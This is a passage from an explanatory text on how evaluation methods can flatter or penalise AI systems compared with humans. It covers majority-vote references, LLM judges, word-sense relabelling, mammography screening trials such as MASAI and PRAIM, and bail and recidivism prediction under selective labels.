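Both assumptions held when the team checked them on pictures of coloured shapes, where the right answer was known. But those systems learned from computer-generated examples, so they had no annotators' mistakes to copy. Systems for SNLI and SST learn from labels that people wrote, so the check is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold for them. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliably correct labels wherever possible, which would show how often a system repeats the vote's mistakes.

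### A majority vote against a single colleague

A majority vote is usually more accurate than one person, so it is also easier to agree with. The next table shows how someone who is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task scores against different references, if everyone is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes. (The majority of three is then right 97.2% of the time.)

| Reference | Agreement |
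|---|---|
| One colleague | 82.0% |
| Majority of three colleagues | 87.8% |
| Majority of three people, including oneself | 91.0% |

If researchers scored a system against the majority vote of three people but scored the people against one another, a system as accurate as each person would appear almost six points better. Scoring a person against a majority that includes their own vote favors the person instead. For a fair comparison, researchers can leave out one person at a time and score both that person and the system against the remaining people.

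An image-generation study, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, shows how much the reference matters. The team used an AI model as a judge of how well images matched a description, and had four people rate 168 of the same images. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. (The version they used gives partial credit for near misses.)

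| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people, average of all pairs | 0.53 |
| Judge and one person | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| Judge and the majority of the four people | 0.73 |

The middle row suggests that the judge is about as good as a person. The team concludes from the last row that the judge's agreement is "higher than any human pair", which is true but compares agreement with a majority to agreement with an individual. The team also reports a fairer comparison, in which each person's ratings correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three people's, and the judge's correlated at 0.70 with the average of all four. On this evidence the judge is at least as good as one of these people and perhaps slightly better, although an average of four is still a little easier to match than an average of three.

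A judge can agree well with people and still have a bias that matters. In a second test, on 40 new prompts, the judge rated images made from one kind of description 0.38 points higher than images made from another, on a scale from 0 to 2. Two people rating the same images found a difference of only 0.03.

When most ratings are similar, a system can come close to the average rating without looking at the item. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people rated figures from scientific papers from 1 to 10. The best AI model came within one point of the people's average on 93.4% of the figures, whereas two people came within one point of each other on only 71.5%. But always guessing 8.13, the average rating for the whole test, would come within one point of the people's average on 87.9% of the figures. Deng and colleagues warn that the 93.4% and the 71.5% measure different things.

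### Questions with no single right answer

Annotators sometimes disagree because they hold different opinions, not because anyone has made a mistake. Suppose 60% of people consider a comment toxic and 40% don't. A system that answers "toxic" matches the majority label and gets full marks. Two people picked at random agree about this comment 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while the system agrees with a random person 60% of the time. The system looks better than people only because it always gives the more common opinion.

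*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring a system by how many people would agree with each of its decisions. To separate opinions from slips, it defines an annotator's "primary label" as the one that person would give most often if asked the same question many times. Some data sets include repeated questions, which show how often people depart from their own usual answer. For the others, the team estimates this rate from the overall pattern of answers. They then remove the estimated slips and compare the system's decision with each annotator's primary label instead of with the majority answer.

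Published systems scored up to 0.95 ROC AUC on a widely used test of detecting toxic comments. ROC AUC is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Gordon and colleagues calculate that a system that predicted every majority label would score only 0.73 against individual opinions. Scoring against individual opinions instead of majority labels makes little difference for tasks such as recognising objects, where people mostly agree.

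They also count word sense disambiguation among the tasks on which people agree, and give the example of whether "java" means coffee or the programming language. That is a much easier choice than many in WordNet, which has separate senses of "say" for speaking aloud and for stating an opinion. When a newspaper quotes a scientist, the reader often can't tell whether the scientist spoke the words or wrote them. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 flagged items.

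Philippov and colleagues therefore also scored every answer after merging similar senses, using groups that Glite had drawn up earlier. The lexicographers' three-way agreement rose to 63.1%. On the 307 flagged items that stayed in the test, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 87.0%. Merging senses can only raise a score, so the team tried random groups of the same sizes for comparison. The random groups raised the language models' accuracy by about 9 to 10 points, while Glite's groups raised it by 19 to 22. Glite's groups therefore remove many distinctions that people and models often make inconsistently.

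Whether the models match lexicographers on these 307 items depends on which senses count as different. With WordNet's original senses, the average kappa was 0.55 between a model and a lexicographer and 0.60 between two lexicographers, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. With merged senses, both figures were about 0.81. These comparisons are fair in that they compare individual raters with each other, not with a majority vote. They slightly favour the lexicographers, though, because an item stayed in the test only if at least two of them had agreed on it.

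### How to check the labels fairly

When a system's score is close to the limit set by wrong labels, researchers often review its apparent mistakes and correct the labels that turn out to be wrong. This favours the system, because nobody reviews the wrong labels it matched. In the example with 1,000 items, the system has 30 apparent mistakes, of which 20 are right answers with wrong labels. Correcting those labels would raise its score from 97.0% to 99.0%. This would move the score further from the system's true accuracy of 96.0%, because the 30 errors it shares with the labels would still count as right answers.

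The corrections also raise the person's score, but only to 96.1%, because 30 labels are still wrong. The system therefore keeps its lead of almost three points, despite making four times as many real mistakes as the person. Reviewing the person's apparent mistakes as well would have uncovered nearly all of the other wrong labels. The ImageNet panel's review of models' mistakes had the same bias.

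To compare the person with the system, reviewers can set the old labels aside and judge only the items on which the two gave different answers. As in the paired test on ImageNet, the other items don't affect the comparison. The two would differ on about 49 items, with the person right on about 40 and the system on about 10 (the figures are rounded). The true gap is therefore 30 items, or 3 points. The paired test gives a *z* of about 4.3 here, so 49 careful judgments would be enough to show that the person is better.

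Reviewers should not know which answer came from the person, the system or the old label. The lexicographers in the 2026 study worked this way, but their review page highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or the models had identified as plausible, to make long lists easier to use. The instructions said that a highlight was not a hint, but it may still have influenced some choices.

The more serious limitation of that study is its choice of items. Only labels that GPT-5.5 disputed could change, so any mistake that GPT-5.5 shared with the labels stayed in the test. Removing 56 items also favoured GPT-5.5. Most of its variants had disagreed with the labels on these items, so removing them could by itself raise its score by up to about one point. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours language models. But Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took no part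 in choosing the items, gained 3.3 and 2.8 points from the changed labels, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5, so most of the improvement is not specific to GPT-5.5.

It could still be specific to language models, which often make the same mistakes. With merged senses, the average kappa was 0.93 between two models and 0.81 between a model and a lexicographer. In one case, the old label and all three models gave "negotiation" in "negotiation text" the sense of a discussion, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. That item was reviewed only because enough variants of GPT-5.5 had rejected the label. To check the 4,554 labels that nobody reviewed, the team counted those that five other families of models all disputed in the same way, and found only 16. This check can't find errors that the models share with the labels.

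To find wrong labels among the undisputed items, people need to review a random sample of them. If they check 300 and find no wrong labels, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rest are wrong, because with a higher error rate they would probably have found at least one. About 45 of the 4,554 unreviewed labels could still be wrong, which could shift a score by almost a point, more than the gap between the top three models.

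Checking a system's apparent successes as well as its failures can lower its score, whereas checking only the failures can only raise it. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 attempts by AI agents at tasks involving software tools, including attempts that the automatic scoring had passed. The experts disagreed with 92 of the automatic verdicts. The scoring had failed some agents that completed the task and passed others that did not. The review took 89 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per task.

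## Breast cancer screening: scoring against later outcomes

The lexicographers' corrected word-sense labels were still opinions, though more careful than the originals. Breast cancer screening has a better reference, because a laboratory can examine tissue and establish whether a woman has cancer. But doctors take tissue only from women whose scans someone found suspicious, so the original readers' opinions still affect which cancers appear in the test data.

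### From mammogram to biopsy

A mammogram is a set of X-ray images of the breasts, usually two of each breast. Screening programmes offer it to women without symptoms. In the United States one radiologist usually reads the images, while many European programmes use two. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German process. Two radiologists read the images independently, and if either finds them suspicious, both discuss them with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. Some women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for laboratory testing.

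Out of every 1,000 women in that study, 118 had scans that went to a consensus conference. The clinics recalled 42 women, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. The 882 women whose scans neither radiologist found suspicious had no further examination, and are recorded as healthy unless a cancer is found later.

A reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) both depend on which cancers count. Researchers can count only cancers found at the screen and then confirmed, or they can add interval cancers, which are diagnosed before the next screen, for example because the woman notices a lump. A longer follow-up also includes cancers found at the next screen. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviews six studies of how often AI readers miss cancers or raise false alarms. Two counted only cancers found at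 the screen, and four added interval cancers from the following 12 or 24 months.

### Cancers that nobody confirmed

Most tests of AI readers are retrospective, meaning that researchers run the system on old mammograms and compare its answers with the records. Suppose it flags a cancer that both radiologists missed. Nobody recalled the woman, so there was no biopsy, and the system's correct answer counts as a false positive unless the cancer surfaced later. (Bail decisions create a harsher form of this problem, since nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.)

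In an invented example, 80 of 10,000 women have a cancer that is visible on the mammogram. The radiologists find 60 of them. The system also finds 60, including 48 that the radiologists found. Of the 20 cancers that the radiologists missed, 10 are diagnosed before the next screen and 10 at the next screen, and the system had flagged 6 in each group.

| Cancers counted | Total | Radiologists' sensitivity | System's sensitivity |
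|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed after this screen | 60 | 100% | 80% |
| Plus those found before the next screen | 70 | 86% | 77% |
| Plus those found at the next screen | 80 | 75% | 75% |

The radiologists and the system are equally good, but only the longest follow-up shows it.

A long follow-up also includes cancers that nobody could have seen on the screening mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, they found no sign of the disease in 82 of the mammograms (69%). A perfect reader would therefore score well below 100% against a long follow-up.

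Interval cancers are still worth counting, because a system can get better at detecting the cancers that radiologists find without getting better at detecting the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of a commercial system on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the shares were 45.0% and 44.5%.

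Longer follow-up reduces the bias towards the original readers, but a more direct remedy is to act on the system's flags. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), mammograms with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. In the study reported in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers approached women whose mammograms the radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part either to have an MRI scan or not. An MRI scan can reveal a cancer that the radiologists missed, years before it might otherwise be recorded.

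### Google's comparison of 2020

The best-known claim that a system reads mammograms better than radiologists came from Google. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020) tested a system on old mammograms from 25,856 women at two British screening centres and 3,097 women at one American medical centre. They counted every cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months of the mammogram in Britain, where women are due for screening every three years, and within 27 months in the United States. Both periods were long enough to include many cancers found at the next screen.

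The team first compared the system with radiologists' decisions in the clinic. In Britain, the system's false-positive rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of the first of the two readers, and its false-negative rate was 2.7 points lower. In the United States, the differences were 5.7 and 9.4 points. The British reduction in false negatives could have been due to chance. The system also had no clear advantage over the final decision of the British double-reading process, which determines whether a woman is recalled.

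The team then had a separate panel of six American radiologists read 500 of the American cases. The system's ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random cancer case above a random healthy one, was 0.740, compared with an average of 0.625 for the panel. The panel's opinions had not affected who had a biopsy, so the labels weren't biased in the panel's favour as they were in the original readers' favour.

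#### Why a test session differs from a clinic

About a quarter of the panel's cases were cancers, roughly 40 times the share in a screening programme. Researchers enrich test sets like this because a panel would otherwise have to read thousands of mammograms to see a few dozen cancers. But enrichment also changes how the panel should judge the mammograms.

Suppose a faint shadow is five times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. In a clinic where 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a woman with this shadow has about a 3% chance of having it. In a test session where a quarter of the cases are cancers, the chance is 63%. A radiologist who notices how common cancers are in the session will flag the shadow there but might clear it in the clinic, so sensitivity is higher and specificity lower in the session. The system uses the same threshold in both.

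ROC AUC partly avoids this problem because it measures how well readers rank the cases, whatever threshold they use. It can't correct for other differences between a test session and the clinic, such as having no patient who depends on the radiologist's answer and no colleague to discuss difficult cases with. Comparing the system with clinical decisions avoids these differences, but the labels then favour the people who made those decisions. McKinney and colleagues used both comparisons, which is more convincing than either alone.

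#### The dispute over the code

Nobody outside the team could repeat the work. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) called the result "a promotion of a closed technology" and objected that the team had not released its code and had left out details needed to rebuild the system. For example, the team did not report the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the network) for two of the system's three neural networks.

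In *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) answered that releasing medical images risks patients' privacy and that the law on liability for medical AI was unsettled. They added that a trained network can leak information about the people in its training data. These are good reasons to withhold the images and perhaps the network, but weaker reasons to withhold the system's answers and the labels, which the critics had suggested releasing as a minimum. Other researchers could at least have used the answers and labels to check the error rates and try other definitions of a cancer.

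#### A later version in British clinics

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) gives results for a later version of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), again with 39 months of follow-up. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, and the first reader found 43.7%. Specificity was 94.3% for the system and 95.2% for the reader.

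These percentages and the published detection rates imply that about 17 in every 1,000 women were diagnosed with cancer within the 39 months. The first reader flagged 7.5 of those 17 and the system flagged 9.3, but the system also flagged about nine more healthy women than the reader did. As with the tuberculosis program in China, the system is less accurate than the reader if all errors count equally, but it finds more of the people who have the disease.

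The researchers also ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the threshold, so a clinic that installs the same software may not get the same balance of errors.

### Letting the system decide only the scans it is sure of

A system that is worse than a radiologist overall can still be better on some scans. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, based a simulation on this possibility, using data from the German screening programme. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

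The system gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1. It clears those below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Vara's researchers call this decision referral. They chose the thresholds on one set of mammograms and tested them on others, including 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two clinics whose data had not been used to develop the system. Because cancers were heavily over-represented, the researchers weighted the results to match the screening population.

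The next table shows the results for those two clinics. The last column is the share of normal mammograms that the system clears without a radiologist.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cleared by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| System alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, clearing the most scans | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
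| Both, clearing the fewest scans | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

In a group of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have a cancer of the kind counted here, one radiologist would find 52 of the cancers and flag about 660 healthy women. The system alone would find 51 and flag about 860. In the main setting, the radiologist and system together would find 54 and flag about 570. The combination therefore finds more cancers and flags fewer healthy women than the radiologist does, even though the system alone is worse on both measures.

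Combining the system with radiologists helps because the system outperformed them on the mammograms it classified with high confidence. A similar division of work lowered accuracy on house numbers, because people were probably better than the network even on the images it handled.

#### What the simulation leaves out

Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that the programme found at screening, so by definition the two readers together found 100% of them. The system could get credit for finding a cancer that one reader missed, but not for one that both missed. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. If that rate applies to Leibig's clinics, the single radiologist's 87.2% corresponds to about 62% of the cancers that screening should ideally catch.

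The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept all of the system's decisions. The team had set the standalone system's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, but at the two new clinics the system's sensitivity was 2.6 points lower than theirs, another sign that thresholds don't transfer well between clinics.

### MASAI: a randomised trial

In a prospective study, researchers follow new patients, and doctors act on at least some of the system's flags. The strongest study of this kind is the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software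 scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists in this analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it. The difference in cancers found was not quite statistically significant at that stage. The table gives the results for the full trial. The detection rates in its first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

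| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

#### The non-inferiority margin

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether women would have more interval cancers if most mammograms were read by one radiologist instead of two. An ordinary significance test can't rule this out, because a small study may miss a real increase. They therefore set a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase they would accept, before they saw the results. The new method passes only if the confidence interval excludes any increase larger than the margin.

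MASAI's margin was 20%, so the confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to end below 1.20. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI method passed. The margin allowed about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women. Whether 44% less reading justifies that possible increase is a value judgment.

The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

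This range is wide for a trial of more than 100,000 women because its width depends on the number of interval cancers, and there were only about 82 with AI and 93 without. For two counts this small compared with the number of women, the ends of the interval are roughly the ratio divided and multiplied by

exp(1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) ≈ 1.35.

If the two groups had had the same number of interval cancers, the confidence interval for their ratio would have run from about 0.74 to 1.35, and the AI method would have failed the non-inferiority test. To pass, it needed a ratio below about 0.89, which a method with exactly the same true rate as double reading would have had only about a one in five chance of getting. MASAI's result is therefore sound, but the AI method passed narrowly and would have failed on the same data with a margin of 10%.

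Passing means little if the margin is too generous. The NHS study of Google's system set a margin of 5%. If that means five percentage points of specificity, the margin allowed about 49 more false positives per 1,000 women, enough to double the first reader's total. The measured difference of about nine per 1,000 is much more informative than the pass.

#### Where the extra sensitivity comes from

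MASAI's sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the gain over the control group comes from the additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000.

Since the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet the total diagnosed over the two years was 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Some of the cancers not found in the control group will probably turn up at the next screen, in which case AI found such cancers earlier. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Even this reference is incomplete, because a biopsy can confirm that a cancer exists but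 can't show whether finding it will help the patient.

The interval cancers in the AI group also seemed less dangerous. For example, 43 were of the more aggressive types, compared with 59 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as description, and a difference of 16 between counts this small could be due to chance.

#### A workflow, not a system

In both groups, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and people decided whom to recall. MASAI therefore compares one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. It supports the claim that the first workflow is at least as good as the second, within the margin. It didn't test whether the software equals a radiologist, because the software never made a decision alone. A radiologist and AI together can outperform a radiologist even when the AI alone does worse, as Leibig and colleagues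 found.

The MASAI result applies only to the workflow the trial tested, so it is not evidence for letting the software clear mammograms without a radiologist.

### PRAIM: ordinary practice in Germany

Eisemann and colleagues' PRAIM project studied a version of Vara's decision referral in ordinary practice. The project covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist using the software cleared a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net prompted the radiologist to look again.

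Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3 in the control group. The study tested whether the detection rate with the software was at most 10% lower than the control group's. Because the whole interval was above zero, the researchers could also conclude that the rate was higher.

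#### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the software, and they could often see beforehand whether it had tagged the mammogram as normal. Some used the software for mammograms tagged as normal and then switched to another program for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted. The control group therefore had a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms than the group read with the software.

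The researchers had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, based on who the radiologists were and whether the software had tagged the examination as normal. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
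| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the difference in cancers found and reverses the difference in recalls. The adjustment is reasonable, and the result on cancers held up under several alternative methods. The team also tested a pretend intervention that should have had no effect and found an effect of 0.8%, but the interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check can't exclude a sizeable remaining bias. MASAI needs no such adjustment, while PRAIM's strength is its breadth, with 119 radiologists and equipment from five manufacturers.

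#### What happened to the alerts

In PRAIM, doctors could also act on flags that would have counted as mistakes in a retrospective test. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%, whereas the earlier simulation had assumed they would accept them all. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers in the AI group. More than a third of these recalls led to a diagnosis, about twice the rate for recalls in general.

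Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also pointed to cancers. The bias from unconfirmed alerts is smaller than in a retrospective test, but it remains wherever a radiologist can overrule the system. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years, which will also show whether the extra detections reduced interval cancers.

Much of the increase in PRAIM was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The detection rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection rates alone can't distinguish earlier treatment from overdiagnosis, so MASAI's count of interval cancers is the better measure.

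The radiologists found 20 cancers among the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read those mammograms. The detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate was 15% lower. This recalculation is the closest PRAIM comes to testing the software's own decisions, but no clinic in the study left those mammograms unread.

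### The next trial

England launched a larger, £10 million trial called EDITH in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Recruitment had begun by early December, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If most of the women take part in two groups of similar size, and the researchers count interval cancers as MASAI did, the upper end of the confidence interval could fall from about 35% above the measured ratio to about 15% above it. A workflow exactly as good as double reading would then have a good chance of passing a 20% margin.

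## Predicting reoffending and deciding bail: outcomes seen only for those released

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. In breast cancer screening, by contrast, researchers who wait long enough learn about many of the cancers that radiologists missed. The missing outcomes for jailed defendants make it hard to test whether software predicts defendants' behaviour better than judges do. Some researchers avoid the problem by giving people and software the same descriptions of past defendants whose later arrests are on record. Others compare software with judges' real decisions and have to work around the missing outcomes.

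### Lay people against COMPAS

American courts use risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. One of the best-known scoring programs is COMPAS, owned by Equivant. As *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes it, a defendant answers 137 questions after arrest, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and the program scores their risk from 1 (low) to 10 (high). By 2018, courts had used it to assess more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

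Dressel and Farid (2018) reported in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each prediction whether they were right.

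COMPAS was right about 65.2% of the 1,000 defendants. The average participant was right 62% of the time, about three points less. The participants matched COMPAS only when Dressel and Farid pooled the answers about each defendant, which raised human accuracy to 67%. With 20,000 answers about 1,000 defendants, the winning side in the comparison was a group of about 20 people. (If their mistakes had been independent, the group would have been right more than 85% of the time, so they must have made many of the same mistakes.)

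The group and COMPAS made the same prediction for 69.2% of the defendants. For the other 308, exactly one of them was right. Based on the two accuracy figures, the group was right about 163 times and COMPAS about 145 times. The paired test used earlier for ImageNet gives a *z* of only 1.0. The group could be up to 5 points more accurate than COMPAS or up to 1.6 points less accurate.

Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS. COMPAS's other questions therefore added little accuracy on these defendants, which helps to explain why people given only a short description of each defendant could match its accuracy.

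### The same test under other conditions

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people but gave only some of them feedback on their answers. They also added data sets in which fewer people reoffended. For two of these, some participants saw ten more facts about each person, such as details of their work, education and drinking.

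The next table shows accuracy in predicting any new arrest, then an arrest for a violent crime, among the 1,000 Florida defendants. Lin and colleagues' own model is a simple statistical formula fitted to other defendants from the same county. For participants who received feedback, the figures cover only their last ten answers, to allow them time to learn.

| Who predicts | Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | New violent arrest (11%) |
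|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' model | 68% | 89% |
| Always "no" | 52% | 89% |

The first column confirms the earlier result and shows that feedback was not the main reason for it, since people without feedback scored only two points lower on the same defendants. This is evidence against the claim in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, that the good performance of lay people in 2018 was likely an artefact of the feedback.

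Feedback matters much more when few people reoffend. Participants were repeatedly told in the instructions that only 11% of the defendants were arrested for a violent crime, yet they still predicted far too many arrests. Those who saw the outcomes gradually corrected this. The 2018 study could not have revealed this tendency to answer "yes" too often, because 48% of its defendants reoffended, and at that rate the tendency reduces accuracy only slightly.

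The 29-point gap between COMPAS and people without feedback is little evidence of how well COMPAS distinguishes defendants who will reoffend from those who won't, since a rule that always predicts "no" is also 89% accurate. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared rankings. In the data set with the lowest reoffending rate, 9%, they took the half of the people each method rated riskiest and measured what share of all actual reoffenders it contained. A random half would contain 50%. When participants had the ten extra facts, the half they rated riskiest contained 58%, compared with 74% for LSI-R (an older risk score) and 80% for the team's own model.

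With only the short descriptions, people generally ranked defendants about as well as the software did. The extra facts didn't make people's predictions worse, but people mostly didn't use them, while the team's model did. The software came out ahead because people were less accurate when reoffending was rare and they got no feedback, and because richer information separately improved the software's ranking.

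A court is closer to the conditions in which the software was more accurate than people. Judges rarely learn what happened to the people they released, and they have much more than five facts to consider, some of them irrelevant or misleading, whereas every fact in the experiment was useful for prediction. But no judges took part in either experiment, and the accuracy of online workers reading a paragraph may be a poor guide to that of a judge who has held thousands of hearings. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026) notes that several commentators still cite the 2018 result to argue that risk scores are no more accurate than lay people.

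### The missing outcomes

Comparing software with real judges requires real decisions, and bail decisions are the most convenient to use. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Guilt and punishment are decided later, and the judge is supposed to consider only what the defendant would do if released. In New York State, the judge may lawfully consider only whether the defendant would return to court.

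The records show outcomes only for defendants who were released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Labels, here the recorded outcomes, are selective when an earlier human decision determines which cases have them. The labelled cases are not a random sample of defendants, because judges released those who seemed safe.

Selective labels also occur outside the courts. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working for a small-loans company that wanted to compare software with its loan officers. The company had repayment records only for loans that its officers had approved. Researchers can therefore check software where it is stricter than people, by seeing whether the loans it would have refused were repaid, but not where it is more lenient, because those loans were never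 made.

Testing the software only on released defendants measures how well it ranks people the judge considered safe enough to release. The test leaves out everyone the judge jailed needlessly, and it can't show whether the software would improve decisions. That depends partly on how well judges already rank defendants. Even weak software would help if judges released people at random, but very good software could add nothing if their ranking were already perfect.

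### Comparing judges of differing leniency

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and their colleagues found a partial solution. In many courts, cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release many people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and researchers can see from the records how those people behaved.

In an invented example, two judges each hear 100 cases assigned at random. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear in court. The stricter judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. Researchers use an algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, then count the ten riskiest as if they had been jailed. Six of those ten had failed to appear, so 12 failures remain among the other 80.

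| Who decides | Released | Fail to appear | Share of the released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Lenient judge, then ten jailed at random | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Stricter judge | 80 | 14 | 17.5% |
| Lenient judge, then ten jailed by the algorithm | 80 | 12 | 15% |

Every outcome in the table is known, because the algorithm only chooses whom to jail from among the people the lenient judge released. Everyone it releases was therefore also released by the judge, so the researchers could observe how they behaved.

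The algorithm's 12 failures should be compared with the stricter judge's 14, not the lenient judge's 18. Jailing more people prevents some failures even if they are chosen at random, as the second row shows, and a court that jailed everyone would have none. Measuring failures as a share of those released doesn't solve this, because a judge who releases only the ten safest defendants will have a very low failure rate without being any better at judging risk. The release rate works like coverage in the house-number case, where the network could raise its accuracy by answering fewer images. Two methods can be compared fairly at the same release rate, or by how many people each has to jail to reach the same number of failures.

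With 100 cases each, a difference of two failures could easily be chance. If each judge had heard 10,000 cases and the proportions had stayed the same, the difference would be about four times its standard error.

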